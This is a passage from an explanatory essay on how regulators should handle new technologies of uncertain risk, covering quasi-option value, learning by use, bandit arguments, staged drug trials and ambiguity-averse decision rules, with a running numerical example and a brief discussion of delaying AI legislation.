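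Pindyck quantifies the effect of sunk costs. In the simplest version of the model, a government can end emissions of a long-lasting pollutant at a one-off sunk cost, while the damage from each unit of pollution changes unpredictably over time. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the government should act once the expected damage avoided equals the cost. Uncertainty raises that threshold. With an interest rate of 4%, no trend in the damage and a volatility of 20% a year, Pindyck's formula doubles it, so the government should wait until the expected damage avoided is twice the cost.

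The lifetime of the pollutant does not appear in this factor. The government should act sooner on a longer-lasting pollutant only because it does more damage in total. Because damage is proportional to the amount of pollution, each unit emitted now does the same harm whatever the government decides later, so the permanence of the harm creates no option value.

None of this amounts to a general case for delay. Sunstein cites the judge Richard Posner, who compares cutting emissions early to buying an option to slow global warming later at a lower cost. Other writers conclude from the same uncertainty that governments should invest less now. Sunstein replies that one has to compare the likelihood and size of the losses on both sides. For climate change, he thought the comparison already favoured larger cuts.

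### When the question is how much

Epstein (1980) proves in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* that the prospect of better information never strengthens the case for the irreversible step in an all-or-nothing decision, whatever the decision-maker's attitude to risk. Epstein found that the result requires a more demanding condition when the decision is about amounts, such as how much of a chemical to permit.

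Let *x* be the size of the first-period step and *y* the second-period choice, which has to come from the set *C*(*x*) that the first step leaves open. Let *zᵢ* be the possible states of the world and *πᵢ* their probabilities after the news arrives. The best expected utility the decision-maker can then achieve is

*J*(*x*, *π*) = max over *y* in *C*(*x*) of Σ *πᵢ* *U*(*x*, *y*, *zᵢ*)

The effect of better information on the first step depends on the slope of this function, ∂*J*/∂*x*, which measures the value of a slightly larger first step. If the slope is concave in *π* at the best *x*, better information calls for a smaller first step or leaves it unchanged. This is because better information spreads out the beliefs a person may end up with, without changing their average, and spreading out the inputs of a concave function lowers its average value. If the slope is convex, better information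 calls for a larger first step or leaves it unchanged. If the slope is neither, the effect depends on the particular information.

One of Epstein's examples fits the intuition behind quasi-option value. A planner can pave some farmland now and more later, but cannot turn a highway back into a farm. The better the information the planner expects, the more farmland it should leave unpaved.

In another example, the prospect of information can make a person less cautious about an irreversible choice. The person divides their wealth among three periods and will learn before the second how well later savings will pay. Money spent in the first period cannot be recovered. Epstein shows that the prospect of this information makes the person save more in the first period if their relative risk aversion (the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when they have 1% more to spend) is below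 1, and less if it is above 1. In the second case, the person has less need to save now because being able to plan better makes the future more secure.

Gollier and colleagues found a similar condition for a substance that people enjoy using but that may prove toxic. People use *c*₁ of it in the first period and *c*₂ in the second. A fraction *δ* of the first amount remains in the body or the environment, and each unit present in the second period does an unknown amount of damage, *x*. Before choosing *c*₂, people learn something about *x*. They want to maximise

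*u*(*c*₁) + E[max E[*v*(*c*₂ − *x*(*δc*₁ + *c*₂))]]

where *u* and *v* are the utilities of the two periods. The inner expectation uses what people know after the news, and the outer one averages over the news they might get. Two properties of *v* determine the answer. Absolute risk aversion, *A* = −*v*″/*v*′, measures how strongly a person dislikes risk. Absolute prudence, *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″, measures how much more a person saves when the future becomes riskier. Better information reduces first-period use only if

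*P* ≥ 2*A*

Prudence has to be at least twice as large as risk aversion for the prospect of learning to reduce use of the substance now, because that prospect has two opposing effects. People will be able to use the substance more efficiently later, which makes them better off and encourages them to use more now. But their later use will depend on what they learn, which makes their future less certain, and prudent people prepare for that by using less now.

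For the standard utility functions with constant relative risk aversion, the condition requires relative risk aversion to be no more than 1. Gollier and colleagues report estimates ranging from 0.1 to 100, so the condition is far from certain to hold. Even when it holds, it guarantees caution only for a certain family of utility functions, and for others when the risk is small or the damage can take only two values. Outside these cases, some improvement in information would lead people to use more of the substance in the first period.

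In one numerical example, the damage is either 0.8 or 1.15 per unit, with equal probability, and 90% of what people use in the first period remains. With a relative risk aversion of 0.5, going from no information to the best information considered reduces first-period use from 10 to 4, or to less than 2 if people also cannot clean up the substance faster than it decays. With a relative risk aversion of 2 and no limit on cleaning up, better information increases first-period use. Adding the limit encourages caution, and the net effect then depends on how good the information is. A slight improvement reduces first-period use at one level of information quality but increases it at a higher level.

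Gollier and Treich therefore say that the rule that more uncertainty calls for more flexibility has a "weak economic basis", although irreversibility by itself does favour flexibility. How much the complications matter for a novelty premium depends on the decision. They do not affect the running example, where the choice is all or nothing and approval is permanent, and Epstein's result implies that this would hold even if the regulator were risk-averse. They matter more when a regulator is deciding how widely people may use a substance that accumulates. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* gives a simpler check for such decisions: the prospect of learning favours flexibility if information is worth more to someone who has kept more options open.

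### The option to wait before regulating

Opponents of early regulation apply the same theory to the regulator's own decisions. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, argues that lawmakers considering AI bills hold a real option. They can legislate now or wait until they know more, and a new law uses up part of that option. Rinehart adds that waiting would not leave AI ungoverned, because the federal government already has more than 500 relevant regulations, standards and other documents, along with powers over consumer protection and product recalls. In comments to the White House science office, the International Center for Law & Economics similarly recommends applying existing laws on matters such as fraud and product safety while evidence accumulates, arguing that new mandates would impose irreversible costs.

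The argument is valid within limits, but a legislature does not stop the technology by waiting. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes precaution as paying a premium to "freeze the status quo" while new information comes in. Where a technology needs no licence, leaving the law unchanged allows its use to spread, which amounts to approval.

Suppose the new technology in the running example has a benefit of 1.2 and needs no licence. By the earlier figures, a temporary ban is then worth 0.55, while leaving the technology alone is worth 0.75 if the legislature can later withdraw it at no cost and 0.4 if it cannot. Rinehart's advice is right in the first case and wrong in the second. If the ban is certain to end when the evidence supports ending it, the two choices are equally good when there is a 57% chance that withdrawal will prove impossible. Waiting to regulate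 keeps the legislature's options open only to the extent that it can still prevent or repair the harm later. Similarly, detecting a danger is of little use if it is too late to act on it, which is a problem for Rinehart's remark that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks.

But laws can be hard to reverse too. If withdrawal is certain to be impossible, the ban is still better only if the chance that it becomes permanent is below about 27%. A legislature can reduce that chance with a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, or by requiring a review when new evidence arrives. Kolstad's results in *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* support this approach. A temporary carbon tax may do better than a permanent one because it leaves more flexibility. Gibson and Tang treat AI regulation itself as an investment, with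 options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it, and recommend continuous monitoring so that governments know when to use them.

Sunset clauses do not return money that companies have already spent on compliance, so they work best for rules that require little equipment or redesign. They also give opponents a regular opportunity to end a rule that is working. Sunstein notes that people sometimes want to give up flexibility, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast, and that a government may want to bind itself against interest groups or its own short-sightedness. A rule that is hard to repeal may then be better, though it will also be harder to correct if it is a mistake.

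Governments also have to maintain the option to regulate later. Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, favours measures that "maximize optionality" under uncertainty about how AI will develop. *Radical Optionality*, a policy proposal on AI, explicitly assumes that governments need a long time to build the capacity to govern the technology well. If they begin only when the uncertainty has cleared, they may not have enough time. A legislature that postpones a ban may therefore still need to pay for experts and testing facilities now, before it knows whether it will use them.

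## When using a technology teaches more than waiting

The premium of 0.3 in the running example depends on learning by waiting, which economists also call *independent learning*. Under *dependent learning*, or *learning by use*, people learn about a technology only by developing or deploying it. A regulator who refuses permission in the first period then loses that period's benefit and knows no more in the second.

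Freeman (1984), in *The quasi-option value of irreversible development*, and Miller and Lad (1984), in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*, independently pointed out that Arrow and Fisher's conclusion no longer holds if a planner can learn about the consequences of development only by developing. In that case, the prospect of information is a reason to develop something.

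Suppose the regulator in the running example can license the new technology at any of 100 sites, which share the benefits and harms equally. Each licence is permanent, and running one site for one period reveals whether the chance of harm is 0.1% or 1.9%. If all the sites together would bring a benefit of 0.9 and an expected harm of 1.0 per period, a regulator who expected to learn nothing would refuse to license any of them. But the expected net harm from licensing a single site is only 0.002 over the two periods, and doing so gives the regulator an even chance of discovering that the other 99 sites are worth licensing. That chance is worth about 0.4, so the regulator should license the one site even though it is expected to do more harm than good.

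### Does the knowledge really depend on use?

Fisher and Hanemann accepted the logic, which they thought "surely requires no algebra", but said that its importance depends on two empirical questions: whether development is the only source of the information, and how much development is needed to get it.

Whether using a technology teaches more than waiting depends on what is unknown. An oil company cannot be sure that there is commercially useful oil off the coast of California without drilling exploratory wells. When the benefits of development are uncertain, as they are here, some development may be the only way to learn about them. Uncertainty about environmental costs is usually different, because biologists can study the medicinal properties of a wild plant without anyone building on its habitat. Fisher and Hanemann thought that most applications of quasi-option value were of this second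 sort. Even so, when they set out their model again in 1989, they flagged independent learning, meaning learning that does not depend on development, as a "very important assumption". Graham-Tomasi adds that people often learn more by conserving a resource than by using it, which strengthens the case for caution. Clearing a forest, for example, prevents people from studying its ecology later.

Whether use teaches more than waiting depends on the technology. A laboratory can test whether a chemical is toxic before anyone sells it, but a drug side effect that strikes one user in 50,000 may not show up until many thousands of people have taken the drug. Economic models of AI adoption make different assumptions about whether learning requires use, so some favour delay and others early use.

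Freeman assumed that any amount of development, however small, would yield all the information. On that assumption, learning by use is a good argument for a pilot site but a bad one for full approval. At a benefit of 1.2, licensing all 100 sites at once is worth 0.4, while licensing one site and deciding about the rest a period later is worth about 0.55. Licensing them all at once is better only when the benefit is above 1.3, the same threshold as with learning by waiting, because the pilot provides the information about the other 99 sites that a research programme would otherwise provide.

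If we learn less from one site than from a hundred, the best number to start with may lie in between. Fisher and Hanemann concluded that the policy implications depend on how quickly the returns from further development diminish. In the abstract of the version published in 1987, they call the finding that quasi-option value is positive "surprisingly robust" to different assumptions about learning.

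### The two-armed bandit

A more ambitious argument is that ambiguity can make a new technology more attractive than an established one with the same best-estimate risk. It comes from the two-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. In the simplest version, the gambler knows how often one machine pays out but not the other.

Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1991), in *Communication of Ambiguous Risk Information*, explain that ambiguity makes no difference to someone who maximises expected utility and plays only once, but that someone who will play repeatedly should prefer the unknown machine. The single play is like the earlier case of the regulator who looked at one period. With repeated play, if the unknown machine pays well, the player can stay with it for as long as they play, and if it pays badly, they can soon switch to the machine they know.

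Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, apply this to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They call the agency's aversion to ambiguous risks "the opposite of what is desirable". In their main example, a patient needs treatment in each of two periods. A period of health is worth 1 and a period of sickness 0. Treatment 1 is known to work half the time. Treatment 2's success rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, with every rate equally likely, so its expected success rate is also one half.

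Two periods of treatment 1 are worth ½ + ½ = 1. Treatment 2 also has a one-half chance of working in the first period. If it works, the estimate of its success rate rises to two-thirds and the patient stays with it. If it fails, the estimate falls to one-third and the patient switches to treatment 1. Starting with treatment 2 is therefore worth

½ × (1 + ⅔) + ½ × (0 + ½) ≈ 1.08

which is about 8% more than starting with treatment 1. (Viscusi and Zeckhauser get 1.085 because they round two-thirds to 0.67.) The whole gain comes from being able to switch. A patient who had to stay with treatment 2 whatever happened would get exactly 1.

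The gain also depends on how much there is to learn. If treatment 2 had already worked in 100 of 200 trials, another success would raise the estimate only to 101/201, or 50.2%, and starting with it would have almost no advantage. More periods of treatment would make the gain larger, because the patient would have longer to use what was learned in the first period.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser also give an example in which a regulator can withdraw a new drug from the market. The drug causes a side effect in 10%, 5%, 1% or 0.1% of users, with probabilities of 5%, 5%, 17.8% and 72.2% respectively, so the best estimate of the rate is 1%. Once the true rate is known, the regulator will withdraw the drug if it is 5% or more. Until then, users face the same risk as with a drug whose rate is known to be 1%. Afterward they are better off, because the average rate is below 0.3% if the drug stays on the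 market.

The manufacturer would prefer the drug with the known 1% risk, since the uncertain drug has a 10% chance of withdrawal and may bring lawsuits. A regulator who fears blame has the same preference. Viscusi and Zeckhauser describe a survey in which 91 American state judges imagined running a drug company. They chose between an old drug with a known 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a patient and a new one whose risk was put at 1 in 150,000 on the best estimate, though some scientists thought it could be as high as 1 in 50,000. Although the new drug was safer on the best estimate, 57% of the judges chose the old one, mostly because they expected less legal liability from it.

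### Who goes first

The argument is simplest when the person who takes the chance also learns from it. But a regulator acts for many people, and those who use a drug early may gain nothing from what their experience teaches. Viscusi and Zeckhauser imagine two patients and a known drug worth 70 to each. A new drug is equally likely to be worth 58 or 80, so it is worth 69 on average, and one person's experience with it will reveal which. If one patient tries it, the other can take the new drug if it proves to be worth 80 and the known drug if it doesn't, for an average of 75. The average across the two patients is then 72. (The article gives 71.5 because it puts the first patient's expected value at 68.) If they tossed a coin to decide who went first, each could expect 72 rather than the 70 they would get from the known drug.

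Medical ethics requires doctors to give each patient the treatment that is best for that patient. Viscusi and Zeckhauser accept this limit. They say early users would have to benefit in expectation, and they are not proposing that anyone accept an expected loss for the sake of others. If there are many later users, learning still has plenty of value under this limit, but the limit rules out approving a drug that is expected to be slightly worse than the alternative just to learn more about it.

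### Randall's reply

Randall argues in *Ambiguity, learning opportunities and risk-neutral regulation* that none of this gives a regulator a reason to seek ambiguity. Randall uses games with urns to separate ambiguity from the chance to switch urns. In the first game, the player draws ten balls from an urn that is half yellow and half red, putting each one back, and wins $10 for every yellow ball. In the other games, the player picks one of several randomly filled urns, each half yellow on average but probably not exactly. Some versions let the player change urns after two draws.

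Without a change of urn, the ambiguous game has the same expected winnings as the known one, $50. The option to change adds to this, by an amount that depends on how much the mix of colours varies between urns. If each urn holds 50 randomly drawn balls, the option adds only about 40 cents, because most urns will be close to half yellow. If every mix of colours were equally likely, it would add about $7. Players who dislike ambiguity would still rather switch to the known urn than to another ambiguous one, and if they dislike it enough, they will prefer the known urn from the start. Randall concludes that people value the opportunity to learn and switch, not ambiguity itself, except perhaps when they are desperate.

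Viscusi and Zeckhauser could accept most of that, since they also trace the gain to learning. The main disagreement is about where the ambiguity comes from. It may arise because treatments differ in quality, with every patient responding to a given treatment in the same way. In that case, what one patient learns is useful to all of them, and Randall thinks organised testing before release would probably be better than leaving patients to experiment on themselves. Testing would reduce the ambiguity and screen out the treatments that failed.

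The other possibility is that patients differ, so a treatment that suits one may not suit another. No trial can fully predict how a particular patient will respond, so patients benefit from having several approved treatments to try, especially for recurring conditions that seldom kill. This ambiguity arises naturally, whatever the regulator does. It is a reason to approve more than one safe and effective treatment, but Randall does not think it justifies approving treatments that are riskier in general.

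This is a good answer where testing before release can settle the question. Viscusi and Zeckhauser's case rests on situations where it can't. They argue that further tests are often extremely expensive, and that the only realistic way to discover rare risks is to allow the drug and watch what happens. Both sides could therefore agree about a particular drug if they agreed on how much a trial would reveal, which was also Fisher and Hanemann's question. (Randall separately rejects the premise that the regulator should be risk-neutral.)

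### A premium, no premium or a discount

The running example now covers all four combinations of learning and reversibility. In each, the regulator either approves the new technology everywhere or refuses it. Full information about the chance of harm arrives by the start of the second period, but when learning comes from use, that information arrives only if the regulator approved the technology in the first period. The figures are the benefits per period required of the new technology, compared with 1.0 for the established one.

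| | Learning by waiting | Learning by use |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible adoption | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Reversible adoption | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The technology is equally ambiguous in all four cases, and the regulator is always risk-neutral and never ambiguity-averse. Yet the novelty premium is 0.3 in one case, zero in two others, and −0.3 (a discount) in the fourth.

One of the two figures of 1.0 is for irreversible adoption when people learn only by use. The regulator learns nothing if it waits and learns too late to act if it allows the technology, so waiting has no quasi-option value. The other 1.0 is the earlier result for free withdrawal, where the regulator can act on the research whatever it decides now.

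The discount is the bandit argument applied to the running example. If the benefit is 0.8 per period, approving the technology for one period has an expected loss of 0.2. There is an even chance that the regulator then finds the harm to be only 0.1 per period. In that case, continued use brings a net benefit of 0.7 in the second period, which adds 0.35 to the plan's expected value. If the technology turns out to be bad, the regulator withdraws it and there is no further loss. The plan therefore has an expected value of 0.15, compared with zero for refusal. At a benefit of 0.7, the expected first-period loss and the expected later gain are both 0.3, so the plan breaks even. With ten periods instead of two, the required benefit would fall to about 0.26, because a good technology would bring gains in nine later periods.

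A discount this large should make a regulator uneasy, for the reason Viscusi and Zeckhauser gave about early patients. At any benefit below 1.0, the people affected in the first period can expect to lose. If the same people are affected in both periods, they may reasonably accept that expected loss in order to learn about the technology. If they are different people, Viscusi and Zeckhauser's ethical condition raises the required benefit back to 1.0.

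The discount shrinks as the loss from withdrawing the technology grows. A loss of 0.3 raises the required benefit from 0.7 to 0.8, and a loss of 0.9 eliminates the discount. Viscusi and Zeckhauser admit that drug regulators do not withdraw drugs as readily as their argument requires. The FDA is reluctant to admit past mistakes, and patients who already take a drug may want to keep it. Viscusi and Zeckhauser cite the diabetes drug Avandia, which stayed on the American market after European authorities removed it over reports of heart attacks. They also argue that an agency that hardly ever has to withdraw drugs is almost certainly too strict. Of the 548 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1975 and 1999, 16 had left the market, according to a study published in 2002. We can't tell whether that is too few without knowing how many good drugs the agency refused.

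### Harms that end the process

The bandit argument assumes that the gambler can recover from losing a few rounds. Randall uses an example from Naevdal and Oppenheimer to show what happens otherwise. A blindfolded person is walking toward a cliff an unknown distance away and is paid for each step. If the fall would be bad enough compared with the pay, it may be best not to take any steps.

Randall gives the example of a farmer whose field has an invisible boundary on one side and who pays a penalty for ploughing past it. If the boundary never moves and the penalty is small, the farmer should plough somewhat further than would be best for a single harvest, because anything learned about the boundary will be useful every year. As the penalty grows, the farmer should explore less, and eventually should stay on land that is certain to be safe. Similarly, in the running example, doubling the harm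 from 100 to 200 would double the required benefit for reversible adoption with learning by use to 1.4, so a technology with a benefit of 0.9 would no longer be worth trying.

Some harms also leave nobody able to act on what they reveal. Suppose a period of use reveals only whether the harm occurs. If society can recover from the harm, an accident will at least lead the regulator to withdraw the technology. But accidents are as rare here as in the earlier case of watching another country, so the required benefit is about 0.996, almost the same as for the established technology. If the harm is a catastrophe that ends the process, the regulator cannot learn from the accident in time and can learn only from having survived, which is weak evidence.

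For harms of this kind, learning by use depends on smaller events that give warning. Suppose that a technology of the bad kind has a 50% chance in each period of producing a recognisable near miss, and one of the good kind never does. The required benefit for reversible adoption is then about 0.87. If the chance of a near miss is only 10%, the required benefit is about 0.98. A first period without a near miss then lowers the probability that the technology is bad only from 50% to 47%, so a regulator would be seriously mistaken to treat it as proof of safety. The warnings must also be related to the catastrophe. A long record of minor faults, all repaired, is little evidence about the risk of a major failure with a different cause.

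One version of Viscusi and Zeckhauser's example seems to show the opposite, that ambiguity is valuable even when failure is fatal. The patient now lives or dies in each of two periods, and anyone who survives both gets a third period of life for certain. With treatment 1, the expected number of periods is ½ + ¼ + ¼ = 1. With treatment 2, a patient who survives the first period has a two-thirds chance of surviving the second, so the expected number is ½ + ⅓ + ⅓, or about 1.17, which is 17% higher.

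But the patient in this version never changes treatment, so learning does not explain why Treatment 2 does better. The reason is that its dangers are concentrated in the cases where it is a bad treatment, and a patient can die only once. The same is true of the running example if the harm can happen only once. Although the two technologies are equally risky over one period, the chance that the harm has not happened after 100 periods is about 37% for the established technology and 53% for the new one, even without learning. If a regulator matched their best-estimate risks over the full 100 periods, ambiguity would give the new technology no such advantage.

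### Staged trials

Regulators of drugs and pesticides already use a compromise between refusing a technology and releasing it to everyone. Testing begins under strict containment, such as in a secure laboratory, and regulators relax it in stages as the results become more reassuring. Randall describes this as learning before we "let the genie out of the bottle". Each stage exposes few people to harm, and regulators see its results before deciding on the next.

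If a trial provided as much information as full use, the right-hand column of the table would not matter for decisions about full approval. The regulator would allow a trial first, and would skip it only if the benefit reached 1.3 with irreversible adoption or 1.0 with reversible adoption. The reversible threshold would be 1.0 because a small trial could provide the same information as full use at a fraction of the loss. The trial itself would be worth running at any benefit above about 0.12 if it covered 1% of the market and stayed reversible.

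Most trials reveal less than that. A small irreversible trial with only a 50% chance of revealing the true risk has the same effect as a research programme with a 50% chance of finishing in time. The benefit needed to approve the technology everywhere at once therefore falls to 1.18. A regulator can justify requiring a large extra benefit for immediate full approval only if the trial it wants first would be informative.

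A trial may be too small to reveal a rare harm. The final stage of testing for an American drug usually includes several hundred to 3,000 patients. If the drug causes a fatal reaction in one user in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that a trial of 3,000 will contain no cases. Among a million users there would be about a hundred. Use after approval therefore provides further evidence about the drug's safety, and regulators have to keep monitoring the drug and be ready to change its label or withdraw it. Of the 548 drugs in the study cited earlier, 45 acquired the FDA's most serious type of warning after they went on sale.

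The result a regulator should demand from a trial also depends on what it believed beforehand. In an appendix, Viscusi and Zeckhauser model a regulator who approves a drug if the estimated rate of side effects after the trial is no higher than a threshold, *t*. Suppose its earlier evidence is equivalent to having seen *a* cases of the side effect among *n* patients. The highest rate it should accept in a trial of *C* patients is then

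*t* + (*nt* − *a*)/*C*

Suppose the threshold is 10%. If the earlier evidence is equivalent to 1 case in 20 patients, a drug can pass a trial of 100 patients with a rate of up to 11%, and a trial of 20 patients with a rate of up to 15%. If the earlier evidence is equivalent to 3 cases in 20, the limits are 9% and 5%. A small trial should not change the regulator's view much in either direction, so a drug that already looks dangerous needs an unusually low rate to pass one.

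Countries that wait to approve a drug can also learn from its use in the country that approves it first. But a foreign record may not be representative. Viscusi and Zeckhauser cite a study by Olson, who found that drugs approved abroad before the United States had higher rates of adverse reactions than drugs that the FDA approved first. One explanation they offer is that companies take their riskier drugs to other countries first. And if every country waits for another to approve a drug first, none of them can learn from its use.

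Once a technology is in general use, regulators can still learn about it by varying how people use it and observing the results. Randall reports that managers of natural resources resisted doing this deliberately. In focus groups, they said they needed to be able to assure the public that each action was the most promising one on the evidence then available. A trial run mainly to learn cannot always meet that standard. Such a trial is easiest to justify when the organisers can stop it and keep its effects within the trial site, which may be impossible with a living organism or anything else that spreads by itself.

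## How ambiguity aversion tightens a safety limit

So far the regulator has treated an even mixture of 0.1% and 1.9% like a known 1%, except when it could learn which figure was right. A regulator that dislikes ambiguity itself will require a larger benefit from the new technology, even if the decision covers a single period, nobody will learn anything and approval is easy to withdraw. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing under ambiguity, and these rules lead to very different limits.

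### Ellsberg's urn

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) presents the classic case for ambiguity aversion. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Before drawing one ball, a player can bet on its colour.

| Bet | Pays $100 for | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Red | 1/3 |
| B | Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| C | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
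| D | Black or yellow | 2/3 |

The player chooses between A and B, then between C and D. Most people choose A and D, a pattern Randall describes as well corroborated by experiments.

No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Someone who prefers A to B because it is more likely to win must think red more likely than black. Someone who prefers D to C for the same reason must think black or yellow more likely than red or yellow, and therefore black more likely than red. The two choices also violate the *sure-thing principle*, one of the axioms from which the statistician Leonard Savage derived expected utility theory. Under this principle, an event that pays the same under both options should not affect the choice between them. A yellow ball pays nothing under A or B and $100 under C or D, so a person who ignores it will choose either A and C or B and D.

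Red is like the established technology and black is like the new one. A player with no reason to expect more black balls than yellow ones would estimate the chance of drawing red and the chance of drawing black at one third each, but still prefers to bet on red. Ellsberg concluded that such a player does not act on any probabilities, even approximate ones, yet chooses deliberately and by a simple rule.

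### Judging by the worst admissible probability

One rule that fits these choices is *maxmin expected utility*. Instead of a single probability distribution, a person has a set Π of distributions they consider admissible. They work out the expected utility of an option *f* under each of them and judge the option by the lowest figure:

*V*(*f*) = min over *π* in Π of E_*π*[*u*(*f*)]

If every mix of black and yellow is possible, the worst-case expected payoff is $33 for bet A, $0 for B, $33 for C and $67 for D. The person therefore chooses A over B and D over C.

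*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) derives the rule by weakening the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Under that axiom, a person who prefers option *f* to option *g* also prefers a mixture of *f* and any third option *h* to a mixture of *g* and *h* in the same proportions. The paper keeps this condition only where *h* pays the same in every state of the world, and calls the weaker version certainty-independence.

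Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened the independence axiom because mixing bets can hedge against ambiguity. A bet on black and a bet on yellow are both ambiguous, but if a fair coin decides which one a player gets, the chance of winning is exactly one third. Mixing a bet with a fixed payment provides no such hedge. They also add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either one. A person who satisfies these axioms and a few standard ones chooses as if by maxmin, with a set of probabilities that can be worked out from their choices. The theorem does not specify which probabilities a regulator should put in the set.

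In the running example, suppose the regulator is still risk-neutral but will not commit itself to even odds. It admits any weight *w* from 30% to 70% on the dangerous model, in which the chance of harm is 1.9%. The expected harm is 0.1 + 1.8*w*, which is highest when *w* is 70%:

0.1 + 1.8 × 0.7 = 1.36

The required benefit is therefore 1.36. The established technology still requires a benefit of only 1.0, because its chance of harm is known, so the novelty premium is 0.36. A narrower range of 40% to 60% would give a required benefit of 1.18. If the regulator excludes no distributions, the worst one puts all the weight on the dangerous model. The regulator then treats the new technology as if it were known to be dangerous, and the required benefit rises to 1.9.

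The choice of set also determines how the limit responds to experience. Suppose the regulator updates every admissible weight by Bayes' rule. If it started with the range from 30% to 70%, fifty periods of use without harm would lower the required benefit from 1.36 to 0.97 and the best estimate of the expected harm from 1.0 to 0.62. The premium would hardly change, but after 200 such periods it would be only about 0.06. A regulator that excluded no weights would still require 1.9, and its premium would never shrink, because evidence cannot reduce a weight of 100%.

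### Giving bad models extra weight

Maxmin takes no account of how plausible the worst distribution is. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed a less drastic rule in 2005, the *smooth ambiguity model*. Millner, Dietz and Heal (2012), in *Scientific Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, write it in this form:

*V*(*f*) = Σ *pₘ* *φ*(*Eₘ*[*u*(*f*)])

The sum runs over the models the decision-maker takes seriously, where *pₘ* is the weight on model *m* and *Eₘ* is the expectation if that model is right. If *φ* is linear, the rule is the same as expected utility. If *φ* is concave, a loss of expected utility under one model matters more than an equal gain under another, so the decision-maker prefers options on which the models agree.

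Klibanoff and his co-authors keep expected utility within each model and for bets on which model is right. They drop the step in which an expected-utility maximizer multiplies the models' weights by their probabilities and treats the result as a single distribution. With a concave *φ*, equal weights on probabilities of 0.1% and 1.9% are no longer equivalent to a known probability of 1%. The sure-thing principle can then fail, as it does in Ellsberg's bets.

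A common choice is the exponential function *φ*(*x*) = −*e*^(−*αx*)/*α*, where a higher coefficient *α* means more aversion to ambiguity. In the running example the required benefit is then

(1/*α*) × ln(½*e*^(0.1*α*) + ½*e*^(1.9*α*))

With *α* = 1, the required benefit is 1.36, the same to two decimal places as under maxmin with weights from 30% to 70%. It is 1.10 with *α* = 0.25 and 1.76 with *α* = 5. As *α* increases without limit, the required benefit approaches 1.9, its value under maxmin with nothing excluded, so that rule is the extreme case of the smooth model.

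The meaning of a coefficient of 1 depends on the units. If every benefit and harm in the example were ten times as large and *α* stayed at 1, the required benefit would be 83% above the expected harm instead of 36%. With maxmin it would still be 36%. Exponential weighting therefore applies a proportionally larger premium to technologies with larger stakes. A regulator may want this, but it has to choose the coefficient with the scale in mind.

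### Minimax regret and partial adoption

Under the *minimax regret* rule, the regulator picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. An option's regret is how much worse it does than the option the regulator would have chosen had it known the true chance of harm.

If the regulator approves the new technology and it proves to be dangerous, the regret is 1.9 − *b*. If it refuses and the technology would have been safe, the regret is *b* − 0.1. The two are equal when *b* is 1.0, so the regulator approves at any benefit above 1.0 and there is no novelty premium. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, notes that policymakers usually keep the status quo unless there is considerable evidence for an innovation. They thereby give more weight to wrongly adopting the innovation than to wrongly rejecting it, and Manski sees no intrinsic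 reason for the difference.

The rule gives a more distinctive answer if the regulator can approve the technology for part of the population. Let *L* and *U* be the lowest and highest values the innovation might have for the whole population, and *W* the known value of the status quo. Manski shows that the share receiving the innovation should be

(*U* − *W*)/(*U* − *L*)

whenever *W* lies between *L* and *U*. At a benefit of 1.2, the new technology is worth 1.1 if it is safe and −0.7 if it is dangerous, while refusal is worth 0. The share is therefore 1.1/1.8, or 61%. Regret can then be at most 0.43, compared with 0.7 for full adoption and 1.1 for refusal. At a benefit of 0.8 the regulator would still approve the technology for 39% of the population, although it expects a loss.

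Manski imagines a disease that kills everyone who goes without effective treatment. Only one of two available treatments works, nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. If a health agency gives everyone the same treatment, it saves either the whole population or nobody. If it gives each treatment to half the population, it is certain to save half. Manski compares splitting the population this way to diversifying investments, and thinks one can reasonably argue for either policy.

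The results can also guide later choices. In another of Manski's examples, pupils under a school district's existing curriculum complete an average of 2.7 of the four grades of high school on time. With an added preparatory programme, the average could be anything from 0 to 4, so the district starts by enrolling 32.5% of pupils. As good results come in, it raises the share each year and enrols everyone after four years. The district applies the minimax-regret rule again each year, so it never makes a worse choice for one group of pupils to benefit the next.

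Some people object that diversification treats similar people differently. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, replies that everyone has the same chance of receiving each treatment, but concedes that they do not all receive the same one. Like site-by-site licensing, diversification fails if the harms spread. Manski's 2009 example was carbon emissions, which affect the whole planet wherever they occur.

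Ambiguity aversion can favour partial adoption too. Suppose benefits and harms are proportional to the share of sites the regulator licenses. A regulator using the smooth model with a coefficient of 1 would license about a quarter of the sites at a benefit of 1.2. The required benefit rises from barely more than 1.0 for the first site, which adds almost nothing to the gap between the models, to 1.64 for the last, which adds to a gap that is already wide. A regulator using maxmin would license every site if the benefit were above 1.36 and none if it were below.

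### The premium depends on the rule and the models

The required benefit in the running example ranges from 1.0 to 1.9, although the best-estimate risk stays the same. The required benefit also depends on which models the regulator includes. Suppose one scientist proposes a third model in which the chance of harm is 5%, and the regulator gives it a weight of 1%, leaving the other two equally likely. The table compares the results when the regulator must either approve the technology everywhere or refuse it.

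| Rule | Required benefit with two models | With the third model added |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 1.0 | 1.04 |
| Maxmin, weights from 30% to 70% | 1.36 | 1.40 |
| Maxmin, nothing excluded | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| Smooth model, coefficient 0.25 | 1.10 | 1.17 |
| Smooth model, coefficient 1 | 1.36 | 1.68 |
| Minimax regret | 1.0 | 2.55 |

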